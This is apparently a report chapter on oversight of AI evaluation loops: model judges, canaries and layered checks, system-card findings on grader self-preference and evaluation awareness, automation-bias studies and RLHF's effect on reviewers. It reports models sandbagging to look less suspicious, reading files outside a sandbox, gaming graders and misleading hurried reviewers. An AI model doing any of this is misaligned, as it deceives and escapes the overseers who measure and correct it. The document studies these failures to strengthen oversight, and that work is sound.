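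Wahi now adds such cases deliberately and calls them canaries, after the security practice of planting a credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. If an agent passes one, the developer investigates before trusting any of the results. A canary can expose a leak that nobody has thought of, because it works however the answers leaked. But an agent that cheated only on some cases could avoid it, and a canary can't detect an optimiser that has only learned which words the judge scores highly.

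### Trying to repair the judge

The code-rating judge was consistently too generous. It rated a service 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the service would run out of memory under sustained load and a human expert rated it 1. It also gave a 4 to a library that contained live login details and silently discarded every error, and it described the library's error handling as defensive.

Wahi spent six rounds trying to bring this judge closer to the reference ratings. With the first prompt, the judge matched the reference exactly on 25 of 54 repositories (46.3%). Over the next four rounds, Wahi tightened the definitions, capped the scores for two known kinds of defect, and added step-by-step verification, but the judge still matched on 23 to 25 repositories each time. In the last round, Wahi kept the rubric the same and had the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after. It then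 matched on 28 repositories, and the mean absolute error fell from 0.72 to 0.57.

Wahi concludes that restricting what a judge can do works better than giving it advice. That may well be right, but the improvement was five repositories over the previous round and three over the first, based on single runs.

One prompt also matched the reference on 80% of a 15-repository subset used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of all 54. If the 15 belong to the 54, it matched on just 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting could explain the drop, but so could the reference ratings. Senior engineers rated only 15 repositories. A model rated the other 39, after it was tuned to within 0.3 points of the engineers' ratings on average. If the tuning subset was those same 15, the 80% figure measures agreement with engineers, while the 51.9% figure mostly measures agreement with another model. Wahi acknowledges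 this and says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

### Five layers of checks

In PROCTOR, the Teacher can advise, but five layers of fixed checks determine the final decision. The first is a sealed environment, where the agent under test has no tools and no access to earlier results. The second separates roles so that no model can both propose and apply a change, and the models that diagnose, edit and grade start afresh in each iteration.

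The third layer is ordinary code that checks each edit before it reaches the Teacher. It rejects an edit that adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions (five if the Critic has asked for a restructuring), tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. The fourth layer is a set of held-out cases that the loop sets aside at the start. The loop reports only the overall pass rate on these cases, so the optimiser can't learn from individual failures. The fifth layer consists of canaries.

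Sealing the environment also caused four cases to time out, because the prompt told the agent to read a file it could no longer open. Adding a line that told the agent to skip this step fixed two of them. The other two worked only after the optimiser wrote a more forceful version of the line and put it above the original instruction.

Across about fifty iterations, the checks logged 13 rejections.

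| Reason for the rejection | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

The six falls in the pass rate are the most informative, because the Teacher had approved all six edits. One of these edits lowered a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The two rejections for too many examples are less informative, because the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples per edit while the check allowed only one.

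When the tests are re-run, a fixed rule rejects any edit that lowers the pass rate. But in the two contract suites with free-form answers, a judge decides which answers pass. The rule would therefore accept an edit that led the judge to pass more answers without improving the agent's work.

The same problem affects the only result that Wahi would defend as evidence of general improvement. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged test could shift a result by one. A judge marked both sets, so the similar gains are evidence against memorisation, but the optimiser may still have learned the judge's preferences.

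No check rejected anything in that run. Diagnosing the failures, writing the edit and grading it took about 15,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes), while running the tests took about 45 million, so skipping the Teacher or the mechanical checks would have saved almost no computing.

### What the checks leave open

Wahi lists three failures that have no mechanical remedy. Two of the three are that the judge requires stock phrases and that it is poor at identifying which faults matter. In one case, a contract clause set an initial term of 36 months with automatic renewal, well beyond what the policy allowed, and also contained a stray semicolon. The agent reported the term, but the judge failed the agent for not reporting the semicolon.

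The Teacher has the usual weaknesses of a judge, and it reviews edits that another model wrote to win its approval. After a rejection, the optimiser can try again up to three times, with access to the earlier objections. By the third attempt, the edit may have improved, or the optimiser may just have learned what this Teacher accepts. The scan for forbidden instructions detects only phrasings that someone thought to include.

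All of this is one author's account of internal systems that outsiders can't inspect. Every model came from the same family, and most suites had fewer than 20 cases. Wahi noticed the failures while working on other things and warns against inferring how common each one is. Such an account is probably more likely to include failures with an obvious symptom, such as a perfect score on six suites, than a gradual drift towards a judge's preferences.

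The account is still good evidence that these failures happen in ordinary commercial work, without an attacker or an unusual model. It is much weaker evidence that the checks are sufficient, because a log of 13 stopped edits would look the same whether the checks had missed three other bad edits or thirty. Wahi leaves the comparison with another optimiser to a companion paper.

### A model that debugs its own tests

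AI laboratories use models to evaluate models on a much larger scale. They report this publicly in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure.

The stated risk is that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could tamper with measurements of its own abilities. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6 because it thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model.

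The second reason is slightly circular, since some of the evidence may have come from software that the model had helped to repair. But the assessment also drew on outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, and on studies of the model's internal activity.

A bigger gap is that both reasons concern only deliberate interference. Nobody intended the parser in Wahi's loop to turn missing ratings into 3s, and a model making quick repairs to evaluation code could introduce a similar fault or miss one. Anthropic comes close to this point when it warns that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It says it is monitoring the problem and developing ways to reduce it.

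OpenAI also relies on a model, an agentic classifier, to rate its research agents, so errors in the classifier could affect how the company judges its own progress.

### Leniency towards work labelled as Claude's

Anthropic often uses Claude models to review transcripts of other Claude models, so it tests whether they favour Claude. In the version for Opus 4.6, the grader reads transcripts of an agent at work and scores the agent's safety from 0 to 10. Some transcripts include unacceptable actions, such as misleading the user or expanding the agent's own permissions. The prompt attributes each transcript either to Claude or to another company's leading model, and Anthropic compares the average scores under the two labels. It repeats the test with and without a reminder that the grader is Claude, and with and without reasoning before the score.

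Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were measurably more lenient when the label was "Claude", especially after the reminder. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of the four variants. An earlier version of Mythos Preview showed a difference of less than 0.1 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The card gives no result for the final version.

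The bias later reappeared in Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5.1. Both rated transcripts more favourably when told that Claude had produced them, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The difference for Mythos 5.1 was clear but small, at 0.1 points out of ten. Developers therefore can't assume that a newer model is free of a bias just because its predecessors were.

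These results are reassuring but limited. Chae and colleagues found a larger effect from the label "your own selection", about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, though their judges scored story elements, not misconduct.

However, an average difference of 0.1 could mean that the grader raises every score by 0.1 points, or that it raises 2% of the scores by five points. The first would hardly matter in a safety audit, but the second could mean that the grader excuses one serious violation in fifty.

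The test also measures only the effect of a label. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic notes that a model different from all the graders wrote the transcripts, so the test can't show whether a grader recognises and favours its own unlabelled work. The test also doesn't detect shared errors. If a grader misses what is wrong with an action, it will give the same high score under both labels, and its measured bias will be zero.

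### The same family on both sides

That limitation matters because Anthropic has cited the test in support of other results. Opus 4.6 scored how well Mythos Preview followed Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic warns that the grader's biases may affect these scores, but doubts that the effect is large, citing the self-preference test. Separately, it says that a model might score well simply because it reasons about situations in the same way as its grader. Changing the name on a transcript can't test for that, but having people score a sample of the same conversations could. Using a grader from another company could also test for it, though less reliably.

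Models from one family now fill most of the roles in Anthropic's main behavioural audit. The audit of Mythos 5.1 consisted of about 4,100 sessions based on roughly 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by hand. Mythos 5 (the previous model) and a variant without safety training acted as investigators, setting up each situation and simulating the people and tools in it. Mythos 5 then judged the transcripts on several dozen measures.

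Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, in its own audit, showed more misaligned behaviour overall than either Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5. This is decent evidence that it didn't simply favour itself, but it doesn't address assumptions that all the Claude models share, since a fault that none of them detects would be missing from every model's score.

Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in the audit, such as very long tasks, work involving several agents, and languages other than English. These are all gaps in the scenarios, and the list doesn't include faults that the judge and the tested model might both overlook.

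Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators have found some recent incidents that its own evaluations missed. For example, in one of thousands of trials at an outside partner, Fable 5.1 read files outside the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic considers the incident minor because the model altered nothing outside the test and didn't hide what it had done. Its evaluations could have missed these incidents because of gaps in the scenarios or because of a shared blind spot, and the published evidence isn't enough to tell which.

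A weaker model can also miss flaws in training tasks that a stronger one will find. Anthropic had used older models to check its computer-use training tasks for ways to cheat. During the training of Mythos 5.1, staff reading transcripts discovered that some of these tasks rewarded the model for guessing login details. A fuller audit showed that about half of the computer-use environments encouraged cheating or left room for it, and Anthropic withdrew them from future runs until it could improve them. It has since found that weaker models catch more of these flaws when given much more computing time and better instructions.

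Mythos 5.1 also reasoned about how its work would be graded. Opus 4.8 looked for such reasoning in training transcripts from tasks whose prompts didn't mention a grader. At the start of reinforcement learning, Opus 4.8 found it in most of the long coding tasks, although Anthropic doesn't think Mythos 5.1 was exploiting the grader in most of these cases. In tasks about alignment and general good conduct, the rate was around 5% at the end of training. These rates, too, depend on how well one Claude model interprets another's reasoning.

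### When people read only what a model flags

Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts of Mythos Preview being tested for dangerous abilities, looking for refusals and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). A researcher then read the twenty transcripts or sections that scored above a set threshold. Anthropic classified one as possible sandbagging. Mythos Preview had obtained the correct answers improperly, then submitted a less accurate solution so that its result would look less suspicious. Two others were flagged only because the grader had seen just part of a long transcript.

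This arrangement uses a researcher's time well and corrects the grader's false alarms, but it doesn't measure what the grader misses. The researcher could estimate that by reading a random sample of the transcripts the grader didn't flag. If 300 of them contained no sandbagging, the rule of three would put the rate among all 980 unflagged transcripts below about 1%, or about ten transcripts at most.

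### What laboratories choose to publish

A laboratory decides which tests to run, which incidents to describe and how. As an unusual check on its choices for the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a nearly finished draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussions. It asked the model whether the draft misrepresented anything or left out important concerns.

Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was "an accurate and unusually candid summary", but had reservations about which details it included. The draft described one outside incident in detail but covered two related observations only in aggregate. It also left out a borderline audit result, and its list of blind spots was missing some that staff had identified. Anthropic replied that it needed other organisations' permission to describe the two observations and considered both less serious than the published incident.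 It also said the audit result was within the range of noise.

The comments are specific enough to be useful, and a reader of the card couldn't have made them. But the reviewer was a model from the same company, and Anthropic had asked it for a summary suitable for publication, so its review can add to an outside review but not replace one.

Critics can also question how a laboratory's published results are interpreted. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a forum post from November, examined the system card for Mythos 5.2. An audit of a Claude-family model is informative only if the model behaves in tests roughly as it does elsewhere. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 audit transcripts, a judge model found internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos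 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The main complaint in cheema's post is that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. The model would look safer in the audit than in use if it is more careful when it suspects a test, but less safe if it treats the test as unreal and takes more risks. Readers can't tell how to adjust the audit's scores without knowing the direction and size of the effect.

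In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, having previously called it very low. The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Outside evaluators had caught those incidents.

The card also rates the risk from automated AI research as low, partly because the model is still much less capable than Anthropic's own researchers and engineers. Testing by METR, an outside group of AI safety researchers, gave results consistent with this rating. But limited ability becomes a weaker reason for a low rating as models become more capable, however well they score in audits by models from the same family.

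## Studies of the people who oversee automated systems

Many of the safeguards described so far rely on a person, such as a caseworker who marks a sample of summaries or a researcher who reads the transcripts a model flags. How much that person helps depends on how many of the machine's mistakes they notice. Psychologists measured this in simulated cockpits long before language models existed.

### Automation bias

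People who work with an automated aid tend to accept its output too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They may follow an instruction that other evidence contradicts, or stop watching for problems and miss the ones the aid doesn't report.

Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students used a flight simulator. They kept a symbol on target with a joystick while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

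The aid failed to announce six events and gave false instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

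The students with the aid still gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 compared with 83.7 for those without it. The aid raised accuracy from 82% to 94% on the 88 events that it handled correctly, and lowered it from 99% to 47% on the other twelve. At those rates, an aid that failed on more than about a fifth of events would lower overall accuracy, though people might be more careful with an aid that failed so often. But an overseer is there mainly for the events that the machine gets wrong, and the overall score doesn't show the drop in accuracy on those events.

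In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error, but that person also had arithmetic to do, and a colleague with no other task might have been more useful. Telling participants that they must verify every instruction made no difference either, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining automation bias to participants helped a little. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

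Mosier, Skitka and Heers found similar errors among airline pilots, so the errors are not limited to students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. Making pilots accountable as part of the experiment had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that weren't there, so asking reviewers afterwards what they checked is not very reliable.

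A log that gives a reason for every approval is weak evidence that anyone weighed the alternatives. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online workers chose the better of two AI answers and explained each choice. Four times per worker, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked. The workers didn't notice in 91% of these cases, and some praised the answer they had rejected. The texts were unfamiliar and the page didn't show the other answer, so a lawyer reviewing a contract would probably notice more of the swaps.

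### The shortcuts that developers use

Software developers ought to be good overseers of coding agents because they know how programs fail. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft.

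The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed files that the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and split the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because small tasks finish quickly. They did most of their checking at the end, and how strictly they checked depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

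Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts in these final reviews. Developers read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they trusted the agent. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that each "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but different models often make the same mistake, so agreement is weaker reassurance than it seems.

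Relying on the tests is risky even when the tests are sound. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, created 500 changes to working software that contradict its documentation but pass all its existing tests. In one example, a program that scores answers no longer requires an exact match and accepts answers with similar meanings. A development loop using that score would start optimizing for a different goal while all the tests still passed.

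The developers interviewed found thorough review hard to keep up because unfamiliar code was slow to understand, and whenever an agent fixed one fault they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, which seems fair. Less experienced developers, or those with smaller budgets, probably have more trouble. Nobody compared the interviewed developers' reviews with a list of known errors, so we don't know how many mistakes they missed.

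### Reviewing a model that has learned to win approval

Unlike the cockpit aid, a language model trained with rewards based on human ratings, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can learn what its users will overlook.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Participants earned more for correct judgments.

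| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs that reviewers approved, before and after training | Reviewers' verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward based on general chat ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

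The models hardly improved at either task, but reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, reviewers who approve 41% of wrong answers let about eight through, and reviewers who approve 65% let 13 through. In the first row, the reviewers ended up less accurate than chance.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the decline, because reviewers used the full three minutes on the questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written by the trained model. Those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a reviewer wrote, even though the model had never seen the tests. The reward's correlation with reviewers' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between reviewers (0.63), so a model that learned to increase its reward also learned a good deal about how to win reviewers' approval.

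Models rewarded for actually being correct misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The experiment used models with about 7 billion weights, which was small even in 2024. People working without a time limit had supplied the correct answers to the questions, so the experiment is strong evidence against hurried review but weaker evidence about what a patient expert would miss.

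A later paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), examined three datasets in which people chose between two answers. The two answers were usually equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable one only modestly more often overall, and in one dataset they often chose the less agreeable one. These results complicate the idea that models mislead people because people reward flattery.

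*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language-model judges on features such as length, jargon and vagueness, and found that the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. In the training data, these features had a correlation of −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with the trained models' preferences. A human reviewer is therefore well placed to notice when a loop starts producing padded or jargon-filled text. Confident arguments with invented statistics are much harder to catch, and they fooled some of the reviewers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

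### Help from another model

A second model could point out errors that reviewers miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained such a model, CriticGPT, at OpenAI. They paid contractors to hide bugs in code written by ChatGPT, then had CriticGPT and other contractors review the code. CriticGPT found substantially more of the hidden bugs than the human reviewers, who typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, people preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time.

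CriticGPT also reported many more trivial or non-existent bugs than people did. Contractors who edited its criticisms wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer false bugs than CriticGPT did alone. But they didn't find more real bugs than CriticGPT. They often deleted its comments but seldom added their own, so their reviews were likely to leave out any bug it had missed.

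OpenAI's team also ran CriticGPT on training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who could read the criticism lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second reviewers who saw no criticism gave answers first rated flawless a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's effect, because the 24% covers only answers it had criticised. Some reviewers may also have deferred to a persuasive criticism. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that model-written arguments for or against an answer changed how plausible people thought it was, even on questions of everyday social behaviour.

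A model can also supply evidence and leave the verdict to the reviewer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared the two kinds of help on 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers. A fact-checking model that searched the web correctly classified 87.7% of the sentences as accurate or inaccurate, while a majority vote of online workers got 80.6% right. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the workers 71.3%. Using the workers' verdicts for those 280 and the model's for the rest added about 30 correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

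Jain and colleagues then gave individual workers different parts of the model's output for those difficult sentences. Showing them only the search results and quotations from web pages raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the model's verdict, which these workers didn't see, was right, and did no harm when it was wrong. Workers who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when the model was right (86%), but significantly less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing workers two opposing arguments, as in a debate, didn't help either.

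With the quotations and a majority vote, people got 84.5% of the 280 right, which brought the combined system to 91.3%, better than either people or the model alone. Some of the gain probably came from practice, though. In a later round, unaided workers had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% across all sentences, and the combined system reached 90.3% without showing workers any evidence. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing workers the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

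Having people check the sentences a model is unsure about works because the model makes more mistakes on those sentences and people find them less difficult than the model does. Mistakes the model makes confidently don't get sent to a person, and a model used as a judge inside an optimisation loop is likely to make more of them.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the irony that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when something goes wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this now applies to AI agents. Users have to pursue their own goals while also approving actions, checking results and anticipating damage, all faster than they can read. After enough requests for permission, they stop paying attention to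 what they are approving. According to the paper, current designs do little to prevent this, and long use gradually weakens the skills and critical judgement users need for oversight.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread through training. If a tired overseer approves a plan because its summary sounds confident, and the developer counts the approval as a success and trains on it, the next model could produce smoother summaries and plans that are easier to skim. Overseers would then check its work even less carefully, and the cycle would repeat. Training can exploit a human overseer in this way without anyone intending it, just as an optimiser exploits an automated judge.

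The paper calls this a potential feedback loop and reports no experiment that tests the whole loop, but other work supports parts of it. Wen and colleagues showed that training a model on feedback from a stand-in for hurried reviewers makes its mistakes harder for real reviewers to catch. Wu found that developers might not notice bad human labels. Swapping a random 10% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. When half the labels were swapped, choosing answers by the reward model's score was no better than choosing at random, yet the chosen answers' scores still rose as the number of candidates grew.

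The claim that overseeing an agent erodes the overseer's skills has less direct support. The paper relies on research into skill loss in other kinds of automated work, users' own accounts, and the developer interview study, which Passi also co-wrote. The fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues improved with practice, but they did the checking themselves, mostly in sessions of one to three hours. That may preserve skill better than clicking "approve" all day.

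One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for users to keep up. But the fact-checkers did improve, which makes the objection stronger than Mitchell and colleagues allow.

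The paper also responds to the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. It accepts that they are necessary, but points out that explanations can mislead and that no interface can fix exhaustion or an employer's targets. The fact-checking results support the claim that explanations can mislead.

The last objection is that training on people's preferences will produce well-aligned models that won't need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that people prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers discourage scrutiny. The preference data suggest that people favor agreeable answers less strongly and less uniformly than this reply implies. The objection still fails, because Wen and colleagues found that reviewers approved more wrong answers even without flattery.

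### What effective review takes

Reviewers need enough time for each item, which limits how many they can review. If a caseworker takes six minutes to read a letter and check its summary, the housing office's 300 weekly letters would take 30 hours, and a random sample of 50 would take five. Mitchell and colleagues propose setting in advance what an agent may do without permission, grouping related changes into one review, and giving reviewers breaks and other tasks. Time alone isn't enough, as the contractors with 50 minutes per example showed.

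McAleese and colleagues say the contractors missed bugs mainly because their reviews were short, but also because they were unfamiliar with particular software libraries. Knowledge fades without use, so the position paper recommends that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. At the housing office, caseworkers could summarise a few letters themselves each month.

The evidence has to come from outside the model under review. A caseworker could read the letter and write down the deadline before opening the summary or the judge's comments. A summary that gives the deadline as "28 May" would then contradict the caseworker's own note of "28 days from receipt". Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording a view first in this way. This demands more of reviewers than the "Verify" label that failed in the cockpit experiment, because they can't do it without looking at the source.

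The office can check whether this works by planting errors, which applies Wahi's canaries to people. If caseworkers catch 12 of 20 planted mistakes, the office can roughly estimate that they miss 40% of real ones. The estimate will be wrong if the planted mistakes are easier or harder to catch than real ones. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their hidden bugs. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the agent. They warn that such tracking is workplace surveillance, and that people can learn to produce figures that look good.

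Finally, a reviewer needs the authority to stop the process. The experiments on text and code measured whether people recognised mistakes, but none tested whether they could act on what they found. Laws can require human oversight without ensuring that reviewers can act. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers shouldn't benefit from approving the output or have targets for how much they approve. Reviewers also need to be able to stop the process without losing too much work. One developer in the interviews said that correcting an agent halfway through a task didn't work, and that they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. A caseworker who finds a wrong court date after an overnight run should be able to keep using the old prompt, even if the new one has a higher average score.

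## What oversight and safeguards must cover in a given application

When a patient leaves hospital, the hospital writes to their doctor about any medicines it has started, stopped or changed. Suppose a group of medical practices uses a language model to summarise these letters and runs an overnight loop to improve the prompt. Most faults in a summary would only waste a few seconds. But patients with arthritis normally take the drug methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. A summary that changes "once weekly" to "once daily" is far worse than a clumsy one, yet a judge might give the two similar total scores.

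The practices require a person to decide or check something at six points in the loop. Code and a second judge can do part of the work at each point.

| Point in the loop | What code can do | What a second judge can do | What needs a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective and harms | Confirm that every listed harm has a test and a limit | Suggest harms that the list leaves out | Deciding which errors could injure a patient, and how rare they must be |
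| Reference labels | Reject labels that have no reason or come from a default value | Point out labels that look inconsistent | Marking summaries against the letters |
| The judge's error rates | Calculate them from the labels | Find summaries on which judges disagree | Marking new summaries, including approved ones |
| Changes to prompts, code or tests | Block edits to tests, labels and rubrics | Describe what an edit removes | Approving edits that affect a listed harm |
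| Release | Compare failures on held-out letters with the limits | Look for new kinds of error | Deciding what staff may use the summaries for |
| Monitoring | Detect unfamiliar letter formats and restore the old prompt | Pick out suspicious summaries | Reading a random sample and stopping the system if necessary |

### The harms to exclude

The pharmacist's list of errors might include a wrong drug, dose or frequency, a missing instruction to stop a medicine, and a missing blood test. Each error needs its own test and limit, because good style can make up for a wrong dose in a total score.

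Checking an answer against each rule separately can also make a judge stricter. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges often find a violation when they check one rule, but miss it when they check the same answer against a longer list containing that rule. In one example, an answer described melatonin as generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking a rule against regulated advice, but found no violation when it checked the answer against OpenAI's whole Model Spec, which includes that rule.

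Every model that Liao and colleagues tested became less consistent as the list grew. Clearer rules and further training of the judge improved consistency, but structured reasoning didn't reliably help. The inconsistency doesn't prove that the stricter verdict is right, so the practices would still have to compare both kinds of verdict with a pharmacist's.

Code can check that every drug name, number and unit in the summary also appears in the letter. This would catch an invented dose but miss a swap. If the instruction in the letter is to stop ramipril 5 mg and start amlodipine 5 mg, and the summary reverses the two drugs, every word and number still matches.

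### The reference labels

Pharmacists have to write the labels by comparing summaries with the original letters. If two pharmacists label the same cases separately, their disagreements will show where the criteria are unclear.

Human reviewers should record the reasons for their verdicts. Netflix does this when testing a model judge that checks its one-sentence explanations for recommending a title, according to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese account of Netflix's engineering blog. Trained raters write a reason with each verdict, and another model checks whether the judge rejected an explanation for the same reason. Without such a check, a judge that rejects a medical summary for its punctuation would be counted as correct even if it missed the wrong dose that led the reviewer to reject it.

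The labelled set also needs enough bad cases. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* suggests ten examples that should pass and twenty that should fail, ranging from obvious failures to subtle ones. A judge that catches all twenty could still miss up to about 14% of such failures in general. That miss rate is acceptable for the guide's own example, an app that writes mottos, but much too high for doses.

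Larger sets take a lot of work. If 5% of summaries are bad, a pharmacist has to read about 2,000 to find 100 bad ones. Planting errors in good summaries is quicker but less realistic.

### A rising pass rate and falling quality

Suppose the judge passes 93% of the summaries. On the cases that pharmacists labelled, it passes 96% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Rearranging the earlier formula for a judge's pass rate gives the share of summaries that are good:

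$$\theta = \frac{0.93 - 0.40}{0.96 - 0.40} \approx 0.946.$$

Of 1,000 summaries, about 946 are good and 54 are bad. The judge approves 930, including about 21 of the bad ones. This judge is better than many real ones, since the judges that AICET tested approved more than three-quarters of incorrect feedback.

After a night of optimisation, the pass rate is 95%. With the old error rates, the formula would put the share of good summaries at 98.2%. But the loop may have found a prompt whose mistakes the judge tends to overlook. If 90% of bad summaries now pass, the share of good ones is only

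$$\frac{0.95 - 0.90}{0.96 - 0.90} \approx 0.83.$$

| | Before optimisation | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that pass | 93% | 95% |
| Bad summaries that pass | 40% | 90% |
| Good summaries, calculated with the old error rates | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Good summaries, in fact | 94.6% | 83.3% |
| Bad summaries approved, per 1,000 written | 21 | 150 |

The practices therefore have to measure the judge's error rates again after each round of optimisation, on summaries from the new prompt. A small sample is enough to detect a deterioration this large. A pharmacist checking 50 randomly chosen approved summaries would expect to find about one bad summary before the change and about eight after it.

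*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the correction still works when the share of good outputs changes, as long as the judge's pass rate for good outputs and its pass rate for bad outputs both stay the same.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives an example in which the condition failed without any optimisation. Two models answered biology questions, and Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased this false deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. A different correction, which used separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. Two versions of a prompt for the same generator will probably differ less than Gemma and Qwen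 do, at least until optimisation exploits a weakness in the judge.

The paper also warns against trusting any correction when the judge barely separates good outputs from bad. Before optimisation, the medication judge's pass rates for good and bad outputs are 56 points apart, so a one-point error in the overall pass rate shifts the estimate of quality by about 1.8 points. Afterwards they are six points apart, and the same error shifts the estimate by about 17 points. The practices would then do better to ignore the pass rate and have pharmacists mark a random sample.

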